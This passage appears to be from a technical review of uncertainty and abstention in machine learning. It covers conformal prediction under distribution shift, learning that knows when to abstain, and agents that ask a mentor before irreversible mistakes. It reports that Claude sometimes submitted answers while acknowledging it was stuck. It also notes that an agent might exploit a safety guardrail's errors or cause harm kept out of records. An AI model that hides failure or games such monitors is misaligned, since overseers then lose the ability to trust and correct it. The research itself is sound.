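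Pretraining can also improve detection by making the test images less novel. Among 54 networks, detection of ImageNet-OOD was much better in those whose pretraining had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the "unfamiliar" images came. The result therefore overstates how well a detector handles real novelty. Users may still benefit, because a network pretrained on a wider range of images will encounter fewer that are new to it. Researchers have begun to build detectors on models that process both text and images, as in *Vision Also You Need* (2026), and the test inputs for these detectors may also have appeared in pretraining.

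Sample outliers are most useful when they are varied. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) derive an upper limit on a detector's error. One term in this limit measures how much the sample outliers differ from those met in use. Adding new kinds of outlier can lower this term and never raises it. The detector's actual error may not fall with the limit, however, and the result assumes that training succeeds. Because varied outliers are expensive to collect, Yao and colleagues create more by blending pairs of existing ones. Compared with earlier advanced methods, this reduced the miss rate by 24% for CIFAR-10 and 44% for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They acknowledge that a network can overfit to its sample outliers and miss those that differ markedly from them.

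Detection is therefore most promising when the likely kinds of unfamiliar input can be listed in advance. An office scanner that sorts invoices from contracts will sometimes receive blank pages, photographs and upside-down sheets, and its developer can collect examples of each. Li and colleagues consider adding an extra class for such inputs the most natural solution. They contrast this with self-driving cars, where unfamiliar situations are known to occur but each one is different.

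Developers also have to decide which changes should trigger a warning. A hospital usually wants a model to read scans from a new machine correctly, not to reject them. Many networks are designed to keep their predictions stable under harmless changes, such as a shift in an object's position. The better this works, the harder it is to detect such changes from the predictions.

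## Abstaining with a guarantee

A confidence or novelty score prevents errors only if someone chooses a threshold at which the system declines to answer. Some methods for choosing the threshold, or the set of inputs to decline, give a mathematical guarantee about the remaining errors.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who began working on the problem in the 1950s with character recognition, found the best rule for a system that knows the true probabilities. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and declining costs d. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore decline when

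p < 1 − d.

If the penalty for declining is d = 0.2, the predictor should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 0.8. This is the threshold L/(1 + L) from the first section, with d = 1/(1 + L). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty vary from input to input.

Chow's rule does not require a full set of probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system only has to know whether p is above the threshold, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But an overconfident system still puts some answers on the wrong side. Predictor B from the first section gave all ten of its answers a confidence above 0.9, and four were wrong. With d = 0.2, the rule accepts all ten at a total cost of 4, while declining all ten would cost 2. A threshold of 0.955 would reduce the cost to 1, because B would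 decline five questions and answer the other five correctly, but finding that threshold takes labelled examples.

### Coverage and selective risk

Selective prediction drops the assumption that the scores are true probabilities. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decisions by language models, uses the standard definitions, in which coverage is the share of inputs the system answers and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Predictor B has 50% coverage and zero selective risk at a threshold of 0.955, and 100% coverage and 40% selective risk at 0.9.

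*Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that novelty detectors also use many of the abstention scores. A developer can measure coverage and selective risk at each threshold on labelled examples, but the measurements apply to new inputs only if the inputs resemble those examples.

### Conformal prediction in three steps

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, uses labelled examples to provide a guarantee for any model. It returns a set of possible answers, and a larger set indicates more uncertainty. Suppose a developer has a trained classifier and a calibration set of 99 labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, and wants an error rate of at most 10%.

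1. Give each of the 99 examples a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The rank is 90% of 100, which is the 99 examples plus the new one.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A picture with probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox" gets the set {cat, dog}. The system can act when the set has one label and decline otherwise. When the output is a number, the score can be the size of the error, and the set is an interval around the prediction.

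The guarantee requires the 99 examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The score of the new input's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls at or below the cut-off exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, so the set contains the correct label with 90% probability. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad, but the sets are then large.

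### What the 90% refers to

Researchers also call this probability coverage, but here the term means how often the set contains the right answer, not how often the system answers. As *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) specifies, it is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, not a guarantee about a particular input. With a single calibration set of 99 examples, the actual rate is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%.

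The average can hide a group with much worse results. If 95% of patients are adults and 5% are children, a rate of 92% for adults and 52% for children gives 90% overall.

The guarantee also does not limit the error rate among the answers a system acts on. Suppose 80% of inputs get a single label and the rest get the set of all labels, which can't be wrong. All the errors then fall on the single labels, so an overall error rate of 10% means 12.5% of the single labels are wrong.

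Exchangeability can fail without any obvious shift. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of jet engines from repeated sensor readings. When the calibration set consisted of whole engines that the model had not trained on, intervals with a 95% target contained the true value 96% of the time on new engines. When it consisted of random readings, many from engines the model had trained on, coverage fell to 90%, and to 78% in the worst range of remaining life, because the model's errors were smaller on those engines than on new ones.

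### How shift breaks the guarantee

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering data sets, with a target coverage of 95%. On familiar data, all four conformal methods reached at least 94.6% coverage on every data set. The researchers then tested the methods under severe shifts, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. For the 11 methods that always return an interval, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75%.

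In one test, models learned to predict the heating needs of buildings with window areas of up to 25%, then made predictions for buildings with 40%. Models built from decision trees repeat the value they learned at the edge of the training data, so they predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square meter, while the true average was 25.4. Conformal calibration widened the prediction intervals by an amount that had been right for smaller windows. The widened intervals contained the true value only 3% to 4% of the time.

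### Weighting the calibration examples

If only the inputs have changed, a developer can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). The weight of an input x is

w(x) = density of x among new inputs ÷ density of x among old inputs.

The cut-off becomes the smallest score at which the examples at or below it have at least 90% of the total weight, including the weight of the new input. If all the weights are 1, this is again the 90th smallest score. Suppose instead that the 99 examples have an average weight of 1 and the new input has a weight of 20. The total is 119, and 90% of that is 107.1, more than the examples' combined weight of 99. No cut-off is high enough, so the method returns every possible answer, which amounts to declining. This happens here whenever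 the new input's weight is above 11.

The weighted version therefore has to know three things:

- The relation between inputs and labels has not changed.
- The new inputs do not come from regions where the old distribution had no probability at all, a condition that *JAWS* (2022) states formally.
- The weights are right. A developer can estimate them from unlabelled new inputs, but Tibshirani and colleagues demonstrated this only on an example with few input variables.

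The new distribution also has to be fixed in advance. A system that uses its training data to choose its next inputs breaks this condition and needs a further extension of the method.

The table shows how the weighted method performed under the severe shifts in the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues.

| Shift | Inputs declined | Answered inputs whose interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings with larger windows, faster yachts, faster naval ships | 100% | None answered |
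| Older concrete | 97% | 67% |
| Power plant in hotter weather | 95% | 93% |
| Air-quality sensor in its first winter | 68% | 95% |
| Jet engines with a new type of fault | 37% | 97% |

Declining is correct where the old data contain no information about the new region. On the concrete data, the method still answered about eight inputs per run and did badly on them. In the sensor and engine data, the new inputs overlapped with the old ones, but the relation between input and correct output had changed. Weighting cannot detect or correct such a change, so the good results on those two data sets are not guaranteed.

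The method would have declined nearly as many inputs even with better estimates of the weights. Under milder shifts, where Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact weights, it declined 28% of inputs when using exact weights and 26% when using estimated ones. It declined inputs mainly because too few calibration examples were similar to them.

### Adjusting the target as answers arrive

An adaptive version, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift but has to learn the right answer after every prediction. It starts with the desired error rate α and adjusts a working target α_t after each step t:

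α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − error_t).

Here error_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the working target, which makes the next sets larger. When the working target falls below zero, the method returns every label and can't miss, so the target rises again. Because the working target stays bounded, the long-run error rate must approach α. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the average error rate over 10,000 predictions is within 1 percentage point of 10%, whatever the inputs and labels. Over 1,000 predictions, it is only guaranteed to be within about 9 points.

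This guarantee applies to the sequence as a whole, so it does not protect the first predictions after a change. A method could also satisfy it by returning every label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time, so users need to check the size of the sets too.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses weights that the developer fixes in advance, such as higher weights for recent examples. Coverage can then fall below its target by at most an amount that depends on how much the distribution has changed, which is usually unknown.

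### Requiring a minimum number of answers

A system can easily meet a limit on selective risk by declining nearly every input. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to guarantee both that at most a share α of the system's answers are wrong and that it answers at least a share β of new inputs. The procedure either certifies a threshold that meets both conditions or certifies none.

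Labelled old examples determine whether the error rate is low enough, and unlabelled new inputs determine whether the system answers enough of them. Liu and colleagues assume that only the inputs have changed and that the weights have a known maximum. They prove that even then, no procedure can succeed for every shift of this kind without knowing the weights, however much data it has. To estimate the weights, they divide the inputs into groups chosen in advance and also assume that the weight is constant within each group.

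In tests on 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued a certificate in 583 with exact weights but in only 8 with estimated weights. None of the certificates was wrong. It issued no certificate for a system moving from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news articles.

### "Knows what it knows" learning

The methods above add a rule for declining to a trained model. Some theorists instead define learning so that a learner succeeds only if it recognizes its limits. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) proposed the strictest such definition, KWIK, in *Knows What It Knows*. The learner has a list of hypotheses, one of which is true. An adversary chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", in which case it then sees the right answer. The learner fails if it gives a single inaccurate answer or if its "I don't know"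 responses reach a fixed bound.

For a finite list of hypotheses and answers without noise, the main theorem limits the number of times the learner says "I don't know" to one less than the number of hypotheses. The learner answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. When they disagree, it says "I don't know" and is given the right answer, which eliminates at least one of them. In one example, the learner predicts whether a fight will break out at a bar with ten regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. There are 10 × 9 = 90 hypotheses about who these two are, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times, although 1,024 different groups of customers could turn up.

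A KWIK learner can determine the correct output for an input it has never encountered. Suppose the cost of a stretch of road is a fixed but unknown weighted sum of three features. If a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. A road with features (0, 0, 1) could still cost anything. With three features, the learner has to ask for the costs of at most three roads. Garov and Chaudhuri apply a similar principle to novelty detection. Their general procedure accepts an input only if it would be familiar in every case consistent with the training data.

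The guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis is on the list. If it is missing, the remaining hypotheses may all agree on a wrong answer, as in the earlier examples where a predictor does not represent a possibility.

The bound can also be too large to be useful. Suppose exactly one 20-digit string of zeros and ones opens a lock. Until the learner has seen that string, any new string could be the right one, so it may output "I don't know" 1,048,575 times. A learner that always predicts "no" would make only one mistake.

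Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* how much allowing a few mistakes can reduce the need to abstain. With k mistakes allowed and H hypotheses, their bound on the number of "I don't know" responses is (k + 1) × H^(1/(k+1)). For a million hypotheses, the bound falls from 999,999 with no mistakes to 2,000 with one and 300 with two. Allowing mistakes is unacceptable if a single one could be irreversible, which the next section covers.

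### Learning with arbitrary test examples

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow the new inputs to come from any distribution, but the learner receives an unlabeled batch of them before deciding which to decline. The learner may answer only a few of the new inputs incorrectly, and it may decline only a few fresh inputs from the old distribution. The second condition prevents it from declining everything.

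Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier on the labelled examples. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees on many of the new inputs, and it abstains on every input where the two disagree. It repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with the first on more than a small share of the remaining inputs. The true rule is one of the classifiers the search covers, so the first classifier can then be wrong on only a small share of those inputs. A deep ensemble also relies on disagreement, but only among the classifiers that random training happens to produce.

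Suppose a machine works only within some range of temperatures. In the training data it worked at every temperature from 10 to 30 degrees and failed at 5 and at 40. The ranges that fit this data differ only between 5 and 10 degrees and between 30 and 40, so a learner that declines to predict there makes no errors.

The main theorem says that, with high probability, the share of errors on new inputs is at most 2ε and the share of old inputs declined is at most ε, where

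ε ≈ √(8 × d × ln(2n) ÷ n).

Here n is both the number of labelled examples and the number of unlabelled new inputs, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the possible rules are. Ranges on a line have a VC dimension of 2, so 100,000 examples of each kind give limits of about 9% and 4.5%. For a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a neural network, reaching ε = 5% would take more than 80 billion examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can in general improve on the √(d ÷ n) dependence, apart from the logarithm.

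The theorem assumes that a single rule from a known class determines all the labels, old and new. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of both old and new data, no learner can always keep both rates below about 3.5%. The guarantee also becomes useless when the old and new inputs do not overlap. The share of new inputs the learner declines is guaranteed only to be at most the share of old inputs it declines plus the distance between the two distributions, which is 100% when there is no overlap. A learner trained only on scans of adults could therefore decline every scan of a child and still satisfy the definition.

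Unlabelled test inputs, taken together, can reveal an attack that no single input would. In one test on handwritten letters, an adversary found letters that the classifier misread and repeated them thousands of times with one pixel slightly altered. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain, answered the repeated letters wrongly because its rule for declining was fixed before the test inputs arrived. A simple version of the new approach declined mostly the repeated letters. In another test, which included capital letters, SelectiveNet identified the capitals as unfamiliar, and the simple version declined mostly capitals.

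### Testing the new inputs first

Finding rivals can take an impractical amount of computation. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) sets a weaker requirement that efficient algorithms can meet. The learner also receives labelled old examples and unlabelled new inputs, but it accepts or rejects the new situation as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate in the new situation, and it must accept if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

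The main theorem gives algorithms for several kinds of rule, including decision trees and rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. One method takes the averages of the inputs, their squares and their products in a new batch and compares them with those of the training distribution. It rejects the batch if they differ and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training data. The squared difference between two polynomials is another polynomial, so its average depends only on the averages the test checked. A polynomial that is close to the true rule on the training data is therefore also close to it on the new data.

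The proofs require the training inputs to follow a simple known distribution, such as a bell curve, and some rule in the class to work well on both old and new data. No learner can guarantee an error rate much below λ, the lowest possible sum of a rule's error rates on the old and new data. When the labels for cats and dogs swap, a rule that is right about the old pictures is wrong about the new ones, so λ is 100% and the guarantee allows any error rate.

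The learner has to accept only when the two distributions are identical. A clinic whose patients are slightly older than those in the training data could get a rejection every time, even if the classifier would have been accurate. Computation is also prohibitive for some classes, such as those where the positive examples form a convex region. Any such learner then needs time that grows exponentially with the number of input variables, while the time needed for ordinary learning grows much more slowly.

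### What is possible without new labels

No method can guarantee accurate answers from unlabelled inputs alone. If the labels for cats and dogs were swapped, a system would receive the same pictures and give the same answers, so at least half of its answers would be wrong either before or after the swap. Without further assumptions, only a system that never answers is guaranteed to avoid errors.

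If the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, such a swap is impossible wherever old and new inputs overlap. Outside the overlap, the system also needs an assumption about the kind of rule it is learning, like the one a KWIK learner uses to work out the cost of a new road.

Zollo and colleagues prove that pairs of answers to unlabelled questions are enough to calibrate a language model's confidence against its consistency, but this guarantee does not extend to accuracy.

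A modest number of labels from the new situation can replace many of these assumptions. If a system answers 59 randomly chosen new inputs and all the answers are right, its error rate there is below 5% with 95% confidence, whatever model it uses. *SHIFT-JEV* relies on labelled batches that may arrive after each change, and it updates the model only if accuracy improves on the new data without falling on the old. Until the first batch arrives, the system's decisions still depend on assumptions about the change.

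## Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Most guarantees for learning systems limit the average harm from mistakes, so they protect users only if no single mistake is too harmful. In online learning, a system learns while it acts. Theorists measure its regret, which is how much worse it does than a reference policy (a rule for choosing actions), and the usual goal is for the average regret per round to approach zero. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds, each adding one unit of regret, has an average regret of 0.001. That is a good result for a film recommender, but a surgical robot with the same record could have killed 1,000 patients.

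### Why trial and error is not enough

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can find out which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice.

Most learning theory assumes away the problem of irreversible mistakes. In some models, the agent's actions do not affect the situations it meets later. In others, someone periodically returns the agent to its starting point, or the agent can always get from any situation to any other. Another approach is to judge the agent only by how well it does from its current position. An agent trapped where every action is equally bad then counts as a success, because it could not do better from there.

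An agent can learn about an action without trying it if a trusted mentor, such as a doctor supervising a surgical robot, shows it what to do. The agent needs a rule for deciding when to ask for help.

### Surviving every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study such rules. In each round, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows which action to take. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The probability of getting through all T rounds is the product

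μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

A payoff of 99.9% sounds safe, but over 1,000 rounds the product is only about 37%.

Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The goal is for both total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. Requiring total regret to approach zero is much stricter than the usual goal, which requires this only of average regret per round. If the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a 1/T risk in each round, the agent's average risk per round approaches zero as T grows, but its chance of surviving all T rounds stays at about 37%.

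The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. It learns only which actions the mentor takes. To apply these to new inputs, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input as the mentor's own choice there. For any inputs x and x′,

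|payoff at x of the mentor's action for x − payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

where the constant L limits how quickly safety can change.

Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks for help is not safe in general. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. In their construction, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies independently between sections, so an answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others.

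Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. The risky action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But the agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess in them. It takes the risky action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are cheap. One version requires a finite VC dimension, the measure of variety from the previous section, and inputs that are not too concentrated in any small region. The other allows an adversary to choose every input but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure. Under either condition, together with local generalization, the regret and the share of rounds with a question both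 approach zero. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every candidate policy a weight. In a few randomly chosen rounds, ask the mentor and reduce the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. In the other rounds, pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If it is farther away than a set distance, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

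The first two steps limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy. The third limits the harm from each departure, because the mentor has already chosen the action the agent takes for a nearby input.

### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, and the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result to agents that also seek reward, in environments where each action affects the next situation and nobody resets the agent. They start the agent and the mentor from the same place and let each follow its own path for T steps. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret includes almost every later step.

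The proof starts with an algorithm that learns well when it sees the correct action in every round, and converts it in three stages:

1. The algorithm learns only from rounds in which it asks, chosen at random.
2. It also asks in unfamiliar situations, which makes it avoid catastrophe.
3. The same algorithm, without further changes, also obtains high reward.

The third stage works because the guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so the proof can choose payoffs that measure how far the agent drifts into situations the mentor would not have reached. Suppose the agent runs for T steps and can earn at most one unit of reward per step. If the guarantee limits the total extra risk to R, the agent loses at most (T + 1) × R in reward compared with the mentor. With R = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, the loss is at most about 10 units.

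The average loss per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help both approach zero, but they can do so very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound on each is T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. The table gives the value of this bound for a million steps.

| Features | Limit on the share of steps with a question |
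|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

The agent may ask less often than this, but with 100 features the theorem guarantees little independence, because the agent needs answers spread across the whole space of situations. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

### Acting on the worst plausible world-model

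Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use Bayesian inference instead of distances. Their agent has a prior over world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. At each step it does the following:

1. Take the most probable world-models until they cover a fixed share β of the posterior, such as 95%.
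2. For every possible policy, find the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. Choose the policy with the best worst case.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor from the posterior, and calculate the expected reward if the mentor acts. If this exceeds the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero, ask the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent does better than the mentor by learning to take the better action more than half the time.

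Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, although the mentor might. A program must be able to check for the event within certain limits on time and memory, but nobody has to describe it in advance or be able to recognize it.

The proof pairs the true world-model with a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, both models fit the data equally well, so no observation can make the second model less probable relative to the true one. As long as the second model is among the models from step 1, the worst-case reward for causing the event is zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

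In the earlier example, engineers had seen a cable carry every load up to 20 tonnes and did not expect it to snap under 40. One twin predicts that it will snap. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would keep this twin and leave the heavier load to the mentor. But harmless new events have twins too, so the agent may also avoid those events.

The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent causes the event first is at most (1 − β) ÷ (prior probability of the twin). If the twin has a prior of 1 in 100,000, keeping this bound below 1% requires a β above 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter note that a period in which the mentor chooses every action would help, because it raises the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

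### Bounding the probability of harm

A separate guardrail could instead reject an agent's dangerous actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the members vote, the majority can overrule the one who correctly predicts harm. Following the most worried member avoids this, but the committee should also consider how plausible each theory is. Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action:

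| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 50% |

The average predicted probability of harm is 6.2%, so a guardrail that allows an average of up to 10% would accept the action, even though the real risk is 50% if theory C is true.

Bengio and colleagues prove two bounds. The first uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, which here is C. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, this theory's prediction is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem includes no estimate of how much data this takes.

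The second bound does not require independent observations. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts. With α = 0.2, the guardrail drops C and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.05, it keeps C and the bound is 50%. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every step. For a prior of 1% and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.0005, so the guardrail keeps some very improbable theories.

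The researchers tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers that exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With an intermediate α, it did about as well as simple averaging. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed when it allowed a 10% risk per step, since 25 such steps give a 93% chance of an explosion.

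The data may also leave unclear what counts as harm. A theory about harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories, so it can reject an action that would cause harm but keep it out of the records.

### What the guarantees need

| | Plaut, Zhu and Russell, and the 2025 extension | Cohen and Hutter | Bengio and colleagues |
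|---|---|---|---|
| Has to be among the hypotheses | The mentor's policy | The true world-model and the mentor's policy | The true theory |
| Mentor | Almost always safe | Trusted not to cause the catastrophe | Not needed for the bound, but could limit overcaution |
| Computation | Slow, because the set of candidate policies can be huge | Intractable except for very simple sets of models | No efficient general method for the posterior or the search for a cautious theory |

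Bayesian agents can reduce the risk of missing the right hypothesis by considering more hypotheses, but this makes the computation harder. Cohen and Hutter's theory allows an agent to consider essentially every computable world-model, but nobody can calculate the posterior over a set that large. They hope that practical approximations will keep the benefits of pessimism. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior, but warn that an agent might learn to exploit the estimator's errors.

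If a task has no mentor who is almost always safe, Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use AI for it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the supervisor would never take those actions. This is a reason to ask mentors what they would do rather than ask them to approve the agent's plan.

### Robots and software agents that can ask

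*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a robot planner that decides when to ask a person for help. A language model proposes four possible next actions, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each. KnowNo then removes the improbable options using conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 labeled scenarios. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there are several. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which one if it sees a metal bowl and a plastic one.

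The table gives results for a robot arm that sorted food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Uncalibrated threshold | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo asked fewer questions than the uncalibrated method and succeeded about as often, but it still asked for help in most tasks. Its guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot can carry out the plan. In a kitchen test, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The target success rate also counts every failure equally, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting an apple in the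 wrong bin.

Newer software agents can also ask for help, but they often don't when they should. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) altered 300 programming and database tasks so that three to five essential details in each were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about those details. The table shows the results for the database tasks, where each model had three attempts.

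| Model | Solved with all details given | Solved when it had to ask | Unclear details it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14% |

None of the four models solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask about unclear details. The scores are low partly because one unresolved detail is enough to fail a task. Newer models have since replaced all four. Asking every question at the start would not have worked. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task but not explore the database, it asked about only 11% of the unclear details.

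Claude did not always ask for help when it noticed a problem. In 45% of its failures in Trinh and colleagues' "alignment" category, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding relevant questions and penalizing irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. Both sets of tasks contained the same three kinds of problem, so the result does not show that the model would recognize a new kind.

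These failures wasted work but did no lasting damage. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 language models in 144 high-stakes scenarios where they could quit the task. Adding instructions about quitting to the prompt substantially improved safety. Quitting requires no mentor but leaves the task unfinished.

### Similar situations with different dangers

All of these methods rely on a judgment of how far past experience applies to a new situation. In the Bayesian methods, this judgment is encoded in the prior, and they give no protection against a catastrophe whose twin has too low a prior. KnowNo relies on the language model's probabilities. The algorithm by Plaut, Zhu and Russell uses an explicit distance, which has to be large whenever the danger is very different from past experience.

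Ordinary measures of similarity can fail this test. Like the mushroom app in the first section, an agent that compares photographs could mistake a poisonous species for an edible one the mentor has approved, and not ask the mentor before recommending it as food.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues reply that the distance between situations can depend on more than their raw measurements. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped just above 3 mm, a description that treated size as a single number might violate local generalization, but a better description would place the two spots far apart. They add that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant stored situation, not the full description or the value of L. They also argue that transferring knowledge between similar situations is fundamental to intelligence.

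The reply shows that a suitable distance may exist, but the agent still has to compute it. Whoever designs or trains the distance measure needs information about the jump in risk to place the two spots far apart. The problem remains even if L is unknown, because the limit on regret is proportional to L. If the risk rises by 50 percentage points over 0.1 mm, L is at least 5 per millimeter. A steeper change in risk means a weaker guarantee over the same number of rounds.

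The researchers acknowledge much of this. They compare the requirement to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they call a major open problem, and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They cannot drop the assumption of local generalization, because without it catastrophe can be unavoidable even when the mentor's policy is simple and the inputs are well spread out.

They suggest that future agents could also learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person may become more careful about food after a serious but nonfatal case of food poisoning. Such experiences could help agents learn which differences between situations matter, but only for dangers that also occur in a milder form.

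## What language models know about their own knowledge

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can respond when someone asks whether it knows the answer to a question. The response may reflect the model's chance of being right, or it may only resemble what people write when they feel sure or unsure.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and probes

A language model's softmax assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a question has lettered options, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. Token probabilities are harder to use for open questions, because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer.

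Stated confidence is a number or phrase in the reply, such as "90% sure". The model generates it like any other text, so it may not match the token probabilities of the answer.

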